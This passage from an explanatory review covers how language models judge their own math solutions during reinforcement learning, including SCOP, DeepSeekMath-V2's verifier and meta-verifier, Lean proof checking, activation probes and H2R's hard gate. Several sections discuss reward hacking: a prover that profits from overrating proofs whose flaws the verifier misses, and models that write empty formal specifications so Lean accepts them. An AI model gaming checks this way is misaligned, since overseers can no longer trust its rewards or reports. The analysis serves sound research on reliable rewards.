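The weighting may do less than this formula suggests. The model gives eight verdicts on each stored solution, and GRPO divides their advantages by the standard deviation. Since every correct verdict on a given solution has the same weight, this division should cancel the weight. But if the solver's answers to a problem were all right or all wrong, the weight is zero and the judge learns nothing from that problem. The weighting would therefore still focus training on problems with both right and wrong answers, where accurate judging matters most for a reward. It clearly improved judging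 accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model and helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model less.

### Why the judge needs current answers

The store keeps only solutions from the last 60 training steps, because a judge trained on older ones might learn to catch mistakes that the solver no longer makes. When Zhang and colleagues kept solutions for longer, the judge was slightly less accurate late in training.

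In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model in three rounds to criticise solutions, then had the model from each round criticise solutions from all three. The third-round Qwen2.5-7B had a critique accuracy of 32.5% on second-round solutions but 24.8% on its own. Bao and colleagues attribute the gap to training on the previous round's mistakes. However, all three versions did worst on the third-round solutions, so those solutions probably also contained subtler mistakes.

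Their remedy, SCOP, has the model solve, criticise and correct its current answers throughout training. Solutions and corrections earn rewards for matching the answer key. For each critique, the method samples several corrections based on it and sets the reward to the share that are right. If a critique of Danny's 12 leads to the right answer in six of eight corrections, it earns 0.75. The method subtracts 1 if hand-written rules detect an invented criticism. The reward depends more on whether a critique leads to right answers than on whether its verdict is accurate, so a vague critique of a correct solution can earn 1 if the corrections leave the answer alone.

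When Bao and colleagues froze the solutions, accuracy rose and then fell within about 1,000 steps. When they used current solutions, accuracy rose and then levelled off. But freezing the solutions also stopped the solver from exploring new ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the decline came from the judge.

### What happened to the error rates

Joint training helped Zhang and colleagues' solvers a little. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 83.6% on MATH500 after joint training and 81.4% after training only to solve, a difference of 11 problems. The smaller model scored the same on MATH500 either way, but on the 2024 AIME it scored 43.0% with joint training and 37.7% without.

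The 7B model remained a lenient judge. It judged 87.2% of its own MATH500 answers correctly, but it would have scored 83.6% by accepting them all. Its accuracy and F1 score together imply that it accepted 414 of its 418 right answers and 60 of its 82 wrong ones, for a false positive rate of 73% and a reward gap of 0.26. Some of the mistakes may be hard to spot, since the same calculation implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted all 418 right answers and 49 of the wrong ones. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B model's verdicts were right 56.7% of the time, about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

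Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the verdicts help choose among 16 sampled answers to the same problem, by giving more votes to answers in which the model was more confident. Compared with a plain majority vote, this raised the smaller model's 2024 AIME score from 52.0% to 57.7% and the 7B model's MATH500 score from 86.0% to 87.2%, but it lowered the 7B model's 2025 AIME score from 21.7% to 19.0%. The verdicts seem to contain some information about which answer to a problem is right. The model judged each solution in the same conversation where it had written it, and the verdicts might contain more information if the prompt presented the solution as a user's.

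Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report both error rates directly in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve a problem, judge its solution and revise it if the verdict was "wrong". For the first stage of training, they sampled 50 solutions to each problem and eight verdicts on each solution, then kept a verdict that agreed with the answer key. They used roughly equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a correct final answer.

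The table shows the rates before and after the second stage. OlympiadBench contains competition problems, and Minerva Math contains university-level questions.

| Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 93.0% → 98.6% | 52.3% → 52.4% | 40.7 → 46.2 points |
| OlympiadBench | 89.6% → 97.8% | 54.1% → 60.7% | 35.5 → 37.1 points |
| Minerva Math | 91.7% → 94.2% | 63.9% → 67.6% | 27.8 → 26.6 points |

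Reinforcement learning made the judge accept more right answers, but didn't make it better at catching wrong ones. The reward probably encouraged this. If the model rejects a right answer, it may replace it with a wrong one, while rejecting a wrong answer increases the reward only if the model can then fix it. Wrong answers are hard to fix; even when Xiong and colleagues told the untrained model whether its answers were right, its accuracy rose by only 1.4 points.

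Even a lenient judge can help a model decide when to revise. Without this training, prompting the model to review and correct its work lowered MATH500 accuracy from 65.4% to 51.4%. After training, revision raised accuracy from 75.8% to 80.2%, though a model trained only to solve problems reached 79.4%. The trained model corrected about 20% of its wrong answers and changed 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. With SCOP, Qwen2.5-7B corrected about 41% of its wrong answers and changed 9% of its right answers to wrong ones.

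All three studies tested models on their own answers and needed an answer key for the training problems. SCOP also used a 72-billion-parameter model to write the first critiques. The training runs lasted from 220 to about 2,000 steps, and the answer key always determined the reward for solving, so the solver could not raise its reward by getting the judge to accept a wrong answer. The studies therefore can't show whether these judges would stay reliable if their verdicts became the reward.

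### A verifier for proofs

A proof has no final number for an answer key to match. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a separate judge, called a verifier, and used its scores to train a model that writes proofs. The method has three parts:

1. **Grading proofs.** Mathematicians gave each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound apart from small errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The verifier lists a proof's problems and then gives its own score. Its reward is 1 minus the difference from the expert's score.
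2. **Checking the criticisms.** The verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. Experts therefore also graded its criticisms, and the researchers used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks that the listed problems exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating.
3. **Rewarding an honest self-score.** The prover, the model that writes the proofs, also criticises and scores its own proof. Before this training, it tended to claim that its proofs were right even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

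For a response in the required format, the prover's reward is

0.76 × verifier's score + 0.24 × (1 − difference between the two scores) × quality of the self-criticism

The table shows the reward if the meta-verifier gives the self-criticism full marks.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
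| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and the highest reward for a good proof. It can't raise the first part of the reward by praising its own work, since that part depends only on the verifier's score. However, a self-score counts as honest if it agrees with the verifier's score, so when the verifier misses a flaw, the prover gets a higher reward for giving itself full marks than for admitting the flaw.

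As the prover improved, the verifier needed to train on harder proofs, which had to be graded first. Shao and colleagues generated many verifier reports on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the ones that found problems. A proof got the lowest score in its reports if enough of them held up, and full marks if no report found a real problem. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no figures. If every report misses a flaw, the proof gets full marks and the verifier learns to accept that flaw.

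The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96. This is weak evidence of better criticism, because the verifier was trained to raise that rating. The competition results are more convincing, since experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. For these hard problems, it started with 64 proofs and 64 reports on each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

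In another test, the prover made 32 separate attempts at each problem from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist, revising each proof in response to its own criticisms. For the same problem, the proofs it scored highest got better grades than its average proof. But the system's own verifier did the grading, so the test doesn't rule out mistakes that the prover and verifier share. Shao and colleagues trained the system over several rounds, but they don't report how the prover would have done without the honesty reward, or whether its proofs would start to exploit the verifier in a much longer training run.

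### Verifiers and proof checkers in 2026

Later work has kept the separate verifier and changed where its labels come from. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trains one with right-or-wrong rewards on a large collection of proofs with human-audited labels, and uses a second language model to keep its reports fluent. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a meta-verifier rewards each report for agreeing with an expert's assessment of the proof. The final system reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight reports are favourable. It had an F1 score of 82.1 on a held-out test, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

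Requiring eight acceptances can improve a lenient judge considerably. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right proofs and 60% of wrong ones on each reading, as in the 100-problem table. If the readings were independent, 66% of the right proofs and only 1.7% of the wrong ones would pass all eight, and the reward gap would rise from 0.35 to 0.65. But readings by one model aren't independent, and more of them won't help if the model never notices a certain flaw.

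The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a judge's accuracy on tests may not predict how useful it is as a source of rewards in reinforcement learning, and that many judges do worse on new kinds of problems.

With a proof assistant such as Lean, the model writes its proof in a formal language and the program checks every step, which removes most of the need for judgement. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean to check the model's own proofs during training. The reward depends on whether the whole proof passes and on which steps, called tactics, succeed. When one tactic fails, the later ones count as failures too. The model can't earn a reward through reassuring language, because it has no effect on Lean's checks.

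Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the original problem. If a translation of Danny's problem leaves out the milkshakes, Lean will accept a proof that he needs to order $7.80 more. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the same flaw in software verification, where a model can write a weak or empty specification that is easy to satisfy but doesn't capture what the program should do. The model being rewarded therefore shouldn't be the only one to decide what the formal statement says. A correct proof also gets no reward if the model can't formalise it, but withholding a deserved reward generally does less harm than rewarding a wrong answer.

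Lean can also provide labels for proofs written in ordinary language. *LeanPRM* (2026) counts a proof as correct if its Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the two versions match. It uses these labels to train a version of Qwen3-4B as a verifier for 500 updates. This reduces the need for human grading, but the labels still depend on the reviewing model's judgement of whether the versions match.

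### Reading the judgement from inside the model

When a model judges an answer, its internal activity may contain information that its "Yes" or "No" leaves out. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tried to recover that information with a probe, a small classifier trained on numbers the model computes internally. They had each of three open models judge its own greedy answers to GSM8K and MATH problems. Just before the model gave its verdict, the probe read the output of 32 attention heads, which are components that combine information from different parts of a text. These 32 were chosen because they best separated right answers from wrong ones in the training data.

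The table compares the probe with the stated confidence, which is based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The third column shows the share of all errors found by reviewing the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. The last column shows results for a probe trained on the other dataset.

| Model and test | AUROC, confidence → probe | Errors found, confidence → probe | AUROC of transferred probe |
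|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.848 → 0.879 | 26.3% → 48.7% | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.873 → 0.858 | 30.8% → 40.2% | 0.819 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.697 → 0.813 | 12.0% → 22.7% | 0.757 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.822 → 0.914 | 20.0% → 25.4% | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.848 → 0.888 | 15.7% → 17.0% | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.696 → 0.865 | 8.0% → 10.1% | 0.595 |

The probe found more errors in all six cases, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. Some of the gains were small because reviewing so few answers limits how many errors can be found. For example, Llama got 49.4% of the MATH problems wrong, so a review of 5% of its answers could find at most 10.1% of the errors, and the probe reached that limit.

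The probe transferred poorly between datasets. Training it on the other dataset lowered AUROC by 0.040 to 0.270, and the model's stated confidence then did better than the probe in five of the six cases. The models' numerical precision and maximum solution length also differed between the two datasets, so the change of problems may not be the only cause.

For training, a bigger concern is that Gulati and Wunder tested only one answer per problem, so their probe may partly be detecting hard problems rather than wrong answers. A simpler detector that used only surface features, such as a solution's length and number of digits, had an AUROC of 0.771 for Llama on MATH even when trained on GSM8K, compared with 0.696 for Llama's stated confidence. This could be because solutions to hard problems tend to be longer.

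The probe also needs thousands of answers labelled using an answer key. Gulati and Wunder caution that it may detect the model's confidence in an answer instead of whether the answer is correct, in which case it would miss confident errors. They did not use the probe as a reward. Training would change the model's answers and internal activity, so a developer would probably have to keep refitting the probe with new labels. Gulati and Wunder suggest that such signals could supplement rewards based on independently checked answers, with explicit tests for reward hacking.

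### No credit for reasoning when the answer is wrong

A developer can also limit the harm that a poor judge can do. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, trained models on problems with three linked questions, giving them solutions to the first two as hints during training. Each response to the third question got a correctness mark and a reasoning score *p* from 1 to 5. The reward was

- 0 if the answer was wrong
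- 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, *p*/4) if the answer was right

The zero for wrong answers is called a hard gate. When the researchers removed it in training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 34.2% of wrong responses had a reasoning score of at least 3, and accuracy fell from 45.65% to 39.13%. The test has only 46 problems, so the 6.52-point drop amounts to three problems, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. The judge's instructions also capped the reasoning score of a wrong response at 3. If that rule applied in the run without the gate, none of those 34.2% scored above 3.

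The judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, not the model in training, and it had a human-written reference solution to each problem. It also decided whether the answer was right, because the third question usually asked for a proof. The study therefore tests a limit on an outside judge with reference solutions and provides little evidence about self-judgement.

The gate probably helps most when every answer in a group is wrong. If the run without the gate used the same weights, a wrong answer with a reasoning score of 3 would receive a reward of 0.3, still less than the 0.7 or more for a right answer. But Tu and colleagues used groups of only two answers, and if both were wrong, the one with better-looking reasoning could receive a higher reward without the gate.

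The same rule could make a self-judge much safer. If an answer key controls the gate, all of Danny's 12s earn zero and all the 3s earn at least 0.7, however the judge scores the working. The judge can still give higher scores to padded or overconfident solutions among the 3s, but it can't make the 12s more likely. However, every problem needs an answer key. The H2R runs used only 105 training problems and took three to four hours each, which is too short to show whether a model would eventually learn to write reasoning that scores higher with the judge without being better.
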